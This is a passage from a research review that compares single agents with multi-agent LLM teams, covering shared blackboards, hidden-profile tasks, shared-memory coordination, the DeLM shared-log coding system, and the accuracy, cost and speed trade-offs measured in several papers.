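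This argument applies almost directly to the all-Qwen version of LbMAS, since its agents all read the same board. One conversation could reproduce most of what they do, except for the private spaces and the cleaner's deletions.

The experiment used GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks in programming, mathematics and question answering. Two programs, AFlow and OneFlow, designed procedures for each benchmark. The table gives the mean score and the total cost of answering the test questions, excluding the cost of designing the procedures.

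| Procedure | Separate agents | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 78.9 ($6.28) | 77.7 ($4.09) |
| OneFlow | 79.0 ($2.14) | 79.4 ($1.71) |

Running AFlow's procedures as one conversation cost 35 percent less, and running OneFlow's that way cost 20 percent less. The paper describes the single conversation's accuracy as equal or slightly better, which is true for OneFlow. With AFlow, accuracy was lower on four of the six benchmarks, including HotpotQA, where it fell by 3.7 points. A single conversation shows each role the entire history, which may distract a role that originally saw only part of it.

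The savings are estimates that treat cached text as free instead of discounted. When measured directly with the open model Qwen-3 8B, AFlow's procedure took 53.5 seconds per programming problem in one conversation and 55.0 with separate agents. OneFlow's procedure was slightly slower in one conversation than with separate agents.

A plain chain of thought averaged 75.3 on the same benchmarks, so it did help to add procedures, which may include several attempts, checks or running code. A single model can follow such procedures too, so a team that beats a plain chain of thought may owe its lead to a good procedure rather than to having separate agents. Teams that mix models are an exception, because one model can't reproduce another's answers. In a small test, AFlow combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the mixture beat the best single-model procedure on two of six benchmarks, by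 0.1 and 0.4 points, and tied on one.

Another way to replace a team is to give one agent a library of skills, each with instructions for a particular kind of work. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that this approaches a team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. But beyond a certain library size, the agent becomes much worse at choosing the right skill, especially when several skills have similar meanings. Having the agent choose a group of skills first, then a skill within it, reduces the problem. A blackboard's control unit makes a similar choice when it picks agents by their descriptions.

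Models trained to reason at length may already produce something like a debate within one chain. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared such models with ordinary ones on 8,262 problems, using another language model to label the reasoning. After adjusting for length, they found that the share of chains containing both questions and answers to them was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The share containing a shift in perspective was 21 points higher. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's chain included an objection to its own assumption about a molecule, while DeepSeek-V3's chain included no correction and ended in a wrong answer.

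Kim and colleagues also found evidence that this behavior contributes to accuracy. A smaller model solved more arithmetic puzzles when they strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise. Small models also began to question themselves more when rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers. This behavior could help explain why debate among copies of a reasoning model adds little, although Kim and colleagues did not test their models in teams.

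## Tasks in which each agent holds part of the information

When each agent has seen something different, as with the three coin tosses, a board can give the others facts they could not have worked out, whereas agents that all read the same exam question have no new facts to share.

Whether such a team is worth its cost depends on why the information is split among agents. If all of it would fit in one prompt, the natural baseline is a single model that reads everything. When the material is too large or too scattered for one context, the baseline is instead a single agent that must search for what it needs.

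### A board for a large collection of files

Data analysts often have to find the right files before they can calculate anything. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, built a blackboard team for data lakes, which are large stores of loosely organized files. It works as follows:

1. Before any question arrives, a language model sorts the files into groups by name, and each group gets its own file agent. The agent looks at samples of its files and works out how to load and clean them.
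2. A main agent receives the question. It can take up to ten actions, each of which is to plan, reason, run code, post a request on the board or give the final answer.
3. A request describes the data that the main agent needs but names no recipient. Every file agent reads it and decides whether its own files could help. A search agent, which looks up background knowledge on the web, does the same.
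4. The agents that can help reply with file names, code for loading the files and advice on cleaning them.
5. The main agent uses or ignores the replies and finally writes a Python program that computes the answer.

The helpers post their replies to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so they can neither copy one another's mistakes nor build on one another's findings. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they named every file needed to answer the question.

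Salemi and colleagues used three benchmarks. KramaBench has 104 questions in six fields, each with its own collection of 5 to 1,556 files. DSBench and DA-Code originally supplied the right files with each question. The researchers pooled the files within each of these two benchmarks and dropped questions that didn't indicate clearly enough which files were needed. DSBench then had 253 questions and 48 files, and DA-Code had 91 questions and 145 files.

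They compared the board with three other methods. In the first, a single agent gets all the files in its prompt and tries again if its program produces an error. In the second, a retrieval program picks the five files that best match the question, and a single agent works with those and can ask the search agent for help. The third is a team with the same helpers as the board, but its leader has to choose which helpers to call. The table gives the average score over the three benchmarks, in percent.

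| Model | All files in one prompt | Retrieval | Leader assigns work | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 1.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.1 | 23.0 | 27.6 | 31.4 |

The blackboard scored highest with all four models, beating the next best method by 2.0 to 4.5 points. On DSBench, the largest of the three benchmarks, it solved 4 to 17 more questions than the leader's team, depending on the model. Only the 17-question lead, with Qwen, is larger than two standard errors, but the blackboard is unlikely to have led with every model purely by chance.

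The single agent with all the files did very badly, and having too much to read was only part of the reason. On the biomedical part of KramaBench, which has just seven files, it scored 10.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 36.8 percent for the board. Unlike the board's main agent, it could not explore the files with code before committing to a program. A stronger baseline would be one agent that lists the files, opens those that look promising and runs code on them. The board's main agent sometimes did this when no helper answered, but Salemi and colleagues did not test this approach as a separate method.

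### Finding the files, and what it cost

Salemi and colleagues also measured how well each method identified the right files. Precision is the share of the chosen files that were right, recall is the share of the right files that the method chose, and F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Benchmark | Score, retrieval | Score, leader | Score, board | F1, retrieval | F1, leader | F1, board |
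|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 28.3 | 32.2 | 37.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| DSBench | 27.3 | 34.4 | 38.7 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| DA-Code | 0.0 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The board found files better than the leader's team did on DSBench and DA-Code. On KramaBench the two found files equally well, but the board still scored 5.4 points higher, so better file discovery cannot fully explain its advantage. The helpers' advice on loading and cleaning may also matter, since one request can bring in advice from several of them. The F1 figures need some caution because, on DSBench, retrieval almost never identified the right files but still got 27 percent of the answers right. Either many answers were easy to guess or the measure missed files that the programs used.

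One question asked for the age of the patient with the lowest "APP-Z score", and the answer depended on choosing the right files. The board's main agent found the ages in one file and the scores in another, and correctly answered 60. The leader's team used a general measure of protein abundance from the wrong file and answered 74.

Budgets were not matched. On a sample of 50 KramaBench questions, the board cost about 1.8 times as much as the leader's team and 2.3 times as much as retrieval, although all three took between 132 and 145 seconds per question. Salemi and colleagues give no cost for the agent that read all the files. All three methods use the same step-by-step procedure, but every helper must read and respond to each request on the board. Salemi and colleagues call the trade-off favorable because the board scored 18.8 percent higher than the leader's team and 54.1 percent higher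 than retrieval. Those gains are averages over all three benchmarks, but the costs come from KramaBench alone, where the gains were 17 and 33 percent. The board therefore cost about one and a half times as much per point of score on KramaBench as the leader's team.

A leader with 1.8 times the budget could call more helpers per step or try each question nearly twice. The results don't include that comparison, so they show that asking every agent works better than asking a selected few, but not that it is the best use of the budget.

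Salemi and colleagues also argue that the board's advantage grows with the number of files. Their clearest case is astronomy, with 1,556 files, where the score rose from 8.5 percent with a leader to 18.0 percent with the board. That is an improvement of about 112 percent, not the 211 percent they report, and with only 12 questions it amounts to roughly one more correct answer. On the legal questions, with 136 files, the score was only 0.3 points higher with the board.

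### Hidden profiles

Experiments in which the agents' combined information would fit in one prompt mostly use the hidden profile, a test that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised for human groups in 1985. In this test, the facts that every member knows favor a wrong option, but the facts that only individual members know show that another option is right once they are combined.

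Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, collected 65 such tasks in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one of them, four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent has one further fact:

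- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out West City, and the two facts about the truck together rule out East Town. North Hill is right because people can still reach it by road. No single private fact rules out either of the attractive options.

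Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time. The best team, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 percent, 31 points below the same model with all the facts. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in teams. People also struggle with these tasks. On three of them, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4 percent. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8 to 23.3 percent on the same three tasks and scored 73.3 percent with all the facts.

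Newer models still have this problem. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Each of Anthropic's models took part in 400 such discussions. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single coin toss would have been right 50 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

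### The cost of splitting evidence that fits in one prompt

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a hidden-profile test and counted the tokens. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B had to choose the best of four candidates, who were scored from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. All the agents saw the same four criteria, on which a decoy scored highest. Each also saw two of the other six, which favored the right candidate. The decoy led by 6 points on the six criteria each agent saw, but the right candidate led by 38 points to 32 across all ten.

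| Method | Correct (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, one answer from each of the five agents | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers, each from one agent's view | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Debate, three rounds | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages taken from other questions | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |

More votes made the result worse because each agent's partial view favors the decoy. Debate scored 17 points higher than voting with nearly the same number of tokens, so communication helped by the usual budget-matched test. But a single model given all the evidence was right five times as often as the debate and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

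Debate also scored below random guessing, which would be right 25 percent of the time, and below debate with irrelevant messages taken from other questions, probably because the real messages kept the agents choosing the decoy. When an agent and its four peers all named the decoy, the agent switched to another candidate 4.4 percent of the time in the real debate and 63 percent of the time with irrelevant messages. The irrelevant messages seem to have ended the agents' agreement on the decoy and left them guessing. The comparison is not exact, because the irrelevant messages made the debate longer and the same four candidate names appeared in every question.

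Agents that share only some of their information may still prefer the decoy. The published totals are consistent with a decoy that is 3 points ahead on each of the four shared criteria and 3 points behind on each of the other six. An agent that knows k of those six sees the decoy ahead by 12 − 3k points. If it knows only its own two, the decoy leads by 6 points. If it knows four, the candidates are tied. The right candidate leads only if the agent knows at least five, so it would have to learn at least three more criteria from the others.

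### Facts that nobody posts

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates, the agents mentioned all their private criteria on only 6 percent of the questions. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, did even worse in an exploratory test on 50 questions. It answered every question correctly when it had all the evidence, but none when the evidence was split among agents, whether they voted or debated. About 94 percent of the text it produced was private reasoning that the other agents could not read.

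Li and colleagues changed how GPT-4.1 agents discussed the three tasks also given to people, to test whether the trouble lies in sharing facts or in using them.

| Change to the discussion | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3 |
| A secretary summarizes what the agents have disclosed in each round | 10.0 |
| Agents learn that others may have different information | 36.7 |
| Agents receive an instruction to share everything | 46.7 |
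| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2 |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 96.7 |

The obstacle was getting the agents to disclose their facts, since they could use the facts once they had them. With only three tasks, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the jump to 96.7 percent is far too large to be noise. Longer discussion did not solve the problem, as accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13.3 percent at 20. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 35 points with three agents and less than one with seven, though the tasks differed between group sizes.

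The secretary's failure is directly relevant to blackboards because a summary can contain only what the agents have already posted. If the decisive fact isn't on the board, summarizing the board doesn't help. The critic and the cleaner in LbMAS have the same limit, since both work on messages already posted. The control unit might not even call the agent that has the missing fact, because nothing on the board indicates that anyone needs it.

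The file agents of Salemi and colleagues had an easier job. The main agent asked for specific data, and the file agents only had to report what they held. They did not have to form an opinion on the final answer, so they had no early choice to defend. Agents may therefore share more of their information when the board contains a question for each gap in the evidence than when it contains a request for everyone to propose a solution.

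Forced disclosure removes the problem, but a program that can put every fact on a shared board can also put every fact in one prompt. The team then needs another advantage to justify its cost. Li and colleagues' results hint at one, since GPT-4.1 teams scored 96.7 percent after full disclosure, while individual agents with the same facts scored only 73.3 percent. Voting alone could explain part of that gap, and Li and colleagues did not compare the teams with a vote among fully informed agents answering independently.

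### Looking at the board again

A fact on the board helps only if the agent that needs it reads it. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, studied this step with a store that held short named entries. Four agents each received an arithmetic task, and two of the tasks were halves of one calculation. In one run, one agent had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and another had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34. Both had to submit the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The prompts described the store as a place for the agent's own intermediate results and did not mention other agents.

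The researchers built the experiment twice, the second time from a written description without access to the original system. The table shows the number of runs, out of 50 with GPT-6 Astra, in which both agents submitted the right product.

| Store and instructions | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with "check your workspace again before submitting" | 49 | 47 |
| Shared store, without that instruction | 1 | 0 |
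| Separate store for each agent, with the instruction | 0 | 0 |

All the agents listed the store's contents at the start, when it was still empty. The partner's result usually appeared one step later. With the instruction, almost every agent checked again after that and found the result. Without the instruction, no agent listed the contents again after its partner had written, and in the only successful run the agents guessed the name of the entry they needed. At least one of the two agents saved its half in all 50 runs with the instruction, but in only 28 and 23 of the 50 runs without it.

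Other models failed mainly because their agents did not save their half of the information to the shared store. In the first version of the main experiment, agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash never did so in 100 runs, and those running on Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50. Yet when the researchers placed both halves in the store beforehand, these two models and two others succeeded in nearly every usable run. Across both versions of the main experiment, when a listing showed one agent's entry to another, an agent read it in 493 of 501 runs.

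GPT-6 Astra saved its results just as often when no other agent could see them, so its agents were probably keeping notes for themselves rather than helping a partner. This suggests that a blackboard program should require each agent to post its results and, as LbMAS already does, show it new entries before it answers. Abrahamsson and colleagues made the task easier than most real ones by putting names such as "C_A" and "C_B" in the questions, so both agents knew what to call an entry and what to look for. A single model with both numbers would not need a store, so the experiment does not test whether a team is worth its cost.

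### How much weight to give a message

Even after an agent shares a decisive fact, the others have to believe it over what they already agree on. Anthropic attributes failures on hidden profiles both to facts that agents never mention and to facts that they do not press once a consensus has formed. Li and colleagues noticed that agents in their better teams recognized when a fact was new and asked what else was missing, while agents in weaker teams quickly agreed on a popular option. This quick agreement may also explain why adding one dissenter helped. Adding four helped less, with 37.5 percent correct compared with 49.2 percent for one.

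Simply telling agents to trust one another more would create a different weakness. An agent that always accepts a lone dissenting report would do well on hidden profiles but badly when a source lies. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 percent accuracy, while Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

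An agent can check another's entry only if their information overlaps, and private facts often have no overlap. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs, two agents with unrelated tasks saved different numbers under the same name, so the second overwrote the first. When the first agent read the entry back, it found 77 instead of its own 52. It could work out the answer from its own question, so it recognized the mistake and submitted 52. The agents that shared a calculation could not check each other this way. If one had posted a wrong digit sum, the other could not have noticed.

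## Shared records in long software tasks

When one agent posts code, another can run it to see whether it works instead of relying on the first agent's claim. Compilers and tests are outside checks, one of the conditions under which communication can help. Unlike exam questions, long software tasks can often be split into parts that agents build at the same time, such as the graphics and sound of a games console. Finishing sooner is also valuable in itself, since many people would pay to get two hours of programming done in one, though few care whether an exam question takes ten seconds or 20.

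The strongest recent results for a shared record come from long software tasks. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, by Yuzhen Mao and colleagues at Stanford University, reports these results for DeLM, a system whose agents share a log and a work queue but have no control unit.

### The log and the queue

DeLM starts two or four copies of an ordinary coding agent. Unlike the agents in LbMAS, each keeps its own memory, and each has its own copy of the project files. The agents work at the same time:

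1. The first agent reads the task, reserves one part of the work for itself and puts other parts in the queue.
2. A free agent claims an item. The first claim wins, and no agent can hold two unfinished claims. Every agent can see who holds which item and whether that agent is still running.
3. An agent with a result that others could use adds a short entry to the log. A FACT entry records a finding, and a FAIL entry records an approach that did not work. Both state the evidence and the conditions under which it holds. A third kind of entry sums up a finished item.
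4. An agent can attach files to an entry. DeLM stores them separately, and other agents can inspect the changes or copy the files into their own project.
5. Each agent assembles and submits a complete solution.

No agent can edit or delete an entry. If an agent finds a mistake in a shared result, it adds a FAIL entry, and the correction follows as a new entry. When an agent reads the log, it gets only the entries added since its last read.

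In one task, agents had to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy left out the comma that Python requires in a tuple (a list-like object) with one element. One agent changed the code that prints Python and posted that this had no effect. A second agent read the note and found another file that built these tuples without the comma. Agents with the shared log solved the task for 12.5 cents, while agents that shared nothing needed 39.9 cents.

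The claims also keep agents from duplicating work. When four agents were designing an optical device, two began to tune the same widths and positions. One saw the other's claim, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design.

### Accuracy and cost per task

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a command line, and ten from DeepSWE v1.1, in which they change large existing programs. They compared it with a single agent that used the same model and coding software (OpenAI's Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Code for Claude Opus 5.5). Each cell gives accuracy, cost per task and average time.

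| Benchmark and model | One agent | DeLM, two agents | DeLM, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, Claude | 81.7%, $20.31, 131 min | 93.3%, $17.91, 65 min | 89.2%, $29.98, 53 min |
| DeepSWE, Claude | 71.7%, $12.01, 50 min | 88.3%, $12.15, 33 min | 90.8%, $24.49, 32 min |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT | 71.7%, $9.01, 27 min | 85.0%, $13.65, 17 min | 81.7%, $23.90, 13 min |
| DeepSWE, GPT | 88.3%, $9.40, 17 min | 98.3%, $16.83, 13 min | 90.0%, $30.87, 12 min |

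With Claude, two agents were more accurate than one at similar or lower cost. On Terminal-Bench, the team scored higher than the single agent, cost less and took less time. With GPT-6 Astra, the two-agent team cost 51 percent more than one agent on Terminal-Bench and 79 percent more on DeepSWE.

Two agents can cost less than one, probably because a coding agent re-reads its whole history at every step, so the total amount it reads grows with the square of the number of steps. If two agents each take half the steps, they read about half as much in total. The saving disappears if they repeat each other's work or spend many steps fitting the parts together.

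Teams of four agents were less accurate than teams of two in three of the four rows. In a team of four, each agent builds a smaller share of its solution and takes more from the others, which creates more opportunities for errors where the parts meet. A defect in one shared component can also spoil several submissions.

Mao and colleagues also report cost per submission, which divides the total by the number of agents, but cost per task is the fairer figure. Two GPT-6 Astra agents cost $6.83 per submission on Terminal-Bench, less than the $9.01 for one agent. However, each submission contains components that the other agent built, so a user who needs one working program must pay for both agents, which costs $13.65. The reported accuracy is an average over all the submissions, so it is what the user would expect from picking one at random.

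If the user could tell which submission was right, the team would do better than its average. A single agent that made two separate attempts would also do better than its average, and its attempts would not share defective components.

Token counts per agent can mislead in the same way. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

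### Ten tasks and three runs

On a set of ten tasks, each task is worth ten points. The 11.7-point gain with Claude on Terminal-Bench is therefore little more than one task in ten, and the largest gain for two agents, 16.7 points, is less than two tasks in ten.

Each setup ran three times, and the spread between runs varied greatly. For GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, the standard deviations were 11.6 points for one agent and 13.2 for two. The standard error of the difference is then

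√((11.6² + 13.2²)/3) ≈ 10.1 points,

so the gain of 13.3 points could easily be chance. For Claude on the same tasks, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the gain is more than four times as large. However, three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and repeating the same ten tasks does not show how DeLM would do on others. The scoring is also somewhat unclear. A score of 81.67 percent on 30 attempts would mean 24.5 solved tasks, so either some tasks earned partial credit or each run included more attempts than the paper describes.

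The researchers chose tasks that had taken Codex at least ten minutes on DeepSWE and between 15 minutes and an hour on Terminal-Bench. They excluded shorter tasks because a single agent often finishes them before coordination can help. The choice did not depend on DeLM's own scores, but the results apply only to long tasks.

The result tables also don't compare the team with independent agents at equal cost. Running Codex twice on each Terminal-Bench task would cost $18.02. If the two attempts failed independently and the user could always recognize a correct one, this would solve 92 percent of tasks. In practice, both attempts would often fail on the same hard tasks, and the user would sometimes pick the wrong attempt, so the true figure lies between 72 and 92 percent. DeLM's 85 percent, at $13.65, falls inside that range. The missing comparison matters less for Claude, where one attempt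 already cost as much as the team.

The researchers also used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, to test SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks took these agents only a minute or two. Two DeLM agents solved 63.7 percent of the tasks at 24 cents per task. A simple single agent solved 54.7 percent at 26 cents, and AOrchestra, a system in which a main agent creates helpers, solved 55.3 percent at 24 cents. Here too the team solved more tasks at about the same cost, although the single agent ran on different coding software.

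In the test by Qi and colleagues, sixteen DeLM agents did poorly at searching documents. On OOLONG, a benchmark that requires exact counting over many short entries, DeLM scored 53.3 percent for 47 cents, while a method that processes the entries with code scored 56.0 percent for 43 cents. Mao and colleagues conclude that a log in ordinary language is unreliable for exact counting. A version that combined DeLM with the code method scored 64.0 percent for 40 cents.

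### What the ablation leaves unexplained

The researchers removed one part of DeLM at a time from the two-agent team on Terminal-Bench to find out which parts matter. The table shows each version's speed relative to a single agent.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DeLM | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Agents share results only after finishing an item | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Agents cannot see who is doing what | 0.87 | 0.82 |
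| Direct messages replace the log | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Removing any one of these parts removed nearly all the speed advantage. When agents couldn't see who was doing what, the team was slower than a single agent because agents claimed overlapping work and discovered the overlap only after doing it. This fits Anthropic's report that, in its own experiments, agents cooperate well when one can call another like a tool, with a defined request and reply, but work poorly as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. DeLM's agents are peers of this kind, and their claims on work replace some of the order that a leader would impose.

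Accuracy hardly depended on these parts. The largest drop with GPT-6 Astra was 3.0 points, when direct messages replaced the log. The largest with Claude was 3.3 points, when agents could not see who was doing what. Even these versions beat the single agent, scoring about 82 percent compared with 71.7 for GPT, and about 90 percent compared with 81.7 for Claude. Most of the accuracy gain remained without the log, so something else must explain it.

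DeLM's gain may come partly from its instructions, which run to several pages and include much that would help an agent working alone. They tell agents to derive their checks from the original task, never to submit with a known failure, and to look for quick tests that can settle a search before it starts. The baselines ran in their default mode, so the systems differed in engineering advice as well as in how the agents coordinate, which Mao and colleagues describe as the only difference. Running a single agent with the same advice would show how much of the gain the advice explains. Some of the gain could also come from each agent having to fit the other's code into its own solution, since it may notice mistakes as it does so.

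Reading the log made up a small share of the total cost, 1.7 to 3.7 percent with Claude and 7.7 to 17.7 percent with GPT-6 Astra, and the share roughly doubled from two agents to four. The log stayed small, averaging between 4,700 and 14,500 tokens at the end of a task, because its entries are short and the files stay outside it. Agents also often copied the shared files, 5,237 times over 720 agent sessions, and in 80 percent of the sessions an agent later fetched a newer version of a file it had already copied.

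### Paying for speed

A shared record does not save time by itself. LbMAS runs its agents one after another, so adding agents makes it slower. DeLM saves time because its agents work in parallel and seldom wait. In one task, the agents had to build a games console with a processor, graphics and sound. A single GPT-6 Astra agent took 27.0 minutes to build these one after another, while two agents took 20.9 minutes and four took 7.5. In another task, one agent shared a program for matching customer records before tuning its settings, so a second agent could start developing the next step on real output.

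The table divides the extra cost per task by the time saved, using the prices and times in the results. It ignores changes in accuracy.

| Benchmark and model | Cost per hour saved, one agent to two | Cost per hour saved, two agents to four |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, Claude | Less than zero | $59 |
| DeepSWE, Claude | $0.51 | $540 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT | $29 | $143 |
| DeepSWE, GPT | $136 | $916 |

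A second agent may well be worth its price to a company that is paying a programmer to wait. Four agents are harder to justify, especially on DeepSWE, where they finished only about a minute sooner than two. The figures for GPT-6 Astra may also slightly overstate the team's advantage. Codex's average times match those in the list used to select the tasks, so the same runs may have been used both to select tasks and to measure Codex's speed. That would favor the team, because a task was more likely to be selected if Codex happened to be slow on it.

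When a task has no natural end, the benefit of speed is getting more done by a deadline. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 two hours on each of two programs and measured the share of hidden tests passed.

| Program | One agent | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ctags | 34.3% | 41.1% | 53.3% |
| pandoc | 30.1% | 38.3% | 50.0% |

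This comparison matches running time but not cost. On ctags, four agents took about 60 minutes to match the single agent's final score after 120 minutes. The team therefore used about 240 minutes of agent time, twice as much as the single agent.

Using a faster model is another way to finish sooner. A single agent running Claude Fable 5.2 in fast mode, at twice the price, would be a fair baseline for a team whose main benefit is an earlier finish. Fast mode would save less time on tasks where the agent mostly waits for programs to run.

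### Boards that hold test results

*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a blackboard to solve programming contest problems, where a solution must be correct and fast. The board holds a description of the problem, candidate strategies, tests, and notes on failures and repairs. The system arranges its program drafts in a tree and at each step picks one to develop, favoring drafts that have scored well and those it has seldom tried. An agent then changes the strategy, writes code, writes tests or repairs a fault. The system runs the result and records any failures on the board, where agents can use them when working on any later draft. Correctness, judged mainly by tests, makes up 60 percent of a draft's score, while efficiency and code quality make up 20 percent each.

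On the 13 problems of a 2025 regional contest in Shenyang, ARIADNE solved three with one submission per problem and seven with up to five. The best rival system solved one and five under the same limits. ARIADNE's lead reflects its tests and tree search as well as its shared blackboard, and a single model could use the same tests.

Checks are even stricter in formal mathematics, where a program can verify every step of a proof. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such a proof divides into many smaller statements, and once one agent has proved a statement, the others can use it without reading the proof. The task therefore seems very well suited to a shared record, but we can't tell from this result alone what using fewer agents would have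 cost.

### Teams that report to a lead agent

Most commercial coding teams have no common log. A lead agent splits the task, hands parts of it to subagents and assembles what they return. The company Vals AI tested this arrangement on 50 web applications, which agents had to build from a written specification. The score is the average share of an application's tests that passed. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) gives these results, with one run per setup:

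| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team with up to five subagents at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, depending on the setup. Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (95 percent interval, 2.3 to 12.4), and that gain shrinks at equal cost. If a single Sol agent's score rose evenly with spending between medium and maximum effort, it would be about 83.5 percent at the team's cost of $3.07, or 1.4 points below the team. If the first extra dollars raised the score most, as is common, the gap would be smaller or gone. However,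 the team was much faster than the single agent at maximum effort.

A single Opus agent at medium effort outscored both Sol teams. The maximum-effort Opus team scored 1.7 points higher than that single agent but cost 30 times as much. Most of the extra spending went on cached text, because each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own working state, which the program resends with every call. Opus teams were also slow because the lead usually sent out builders and testers in successive waves.

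In DeLM's tests with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both models ran at a very high effort setting. In Vals AI's figures, Opus did no better at maximum effort than at medium, which cost a sixth as much. If that also holds for Terminal-Bench, several single attempts at medium effort would fit into DeLM's budget and might be a stronger baseline.

The DeLM experiments also included teams with a lead agent, and the results were similar. On Terminal-Bench, Codex with subagents was as accurate as Codex alone and somewhat faster, but cost 2.9 times as much. Adding subagents to Claude Code raised its cost by half and made it slower. On DeepSWE, it also lowered accuracy from 71.7 to 50.0 percent. Most of the failed runs there ended without a solution or ran out of time, often because the software shut down subagents after ten idle minutes, so part of the loss comes from that timeout setting rather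 than the team design.

DeLM did better than these teams at lower cost, which suggests that how agents coordinate matters. But DeLM differs from them in several ways at once, including the leader, the log, the queue and the instructions.

### Which tasks divide

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently. In the others, they reported to a leader, talked to one another, or did both. The researchers gave each team the same maximum number of steps in total as a single agent, so each agent in a team got fewer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

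| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 55 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | 21 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | 56 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read company filings while others look at regulatory news and business operations, and a leader then combines their findings. But in the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A team split the recipe lookup, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, and two of them did nothing useful.

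The independent team did worst on five of the six benchmarks, but it is not a fair test of voting because the program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or counting answers.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results and found that teams gain less as the single agent gets better. In that model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z,

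where z is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.17, or roughly 45 percent accuracy, and is negative above that. The general trend is fairly well supported, but the 45 percent figure is not. The 95 percent interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second were exact, the crossing point could lie anywhere from z = −0.31 to z = 0.66.

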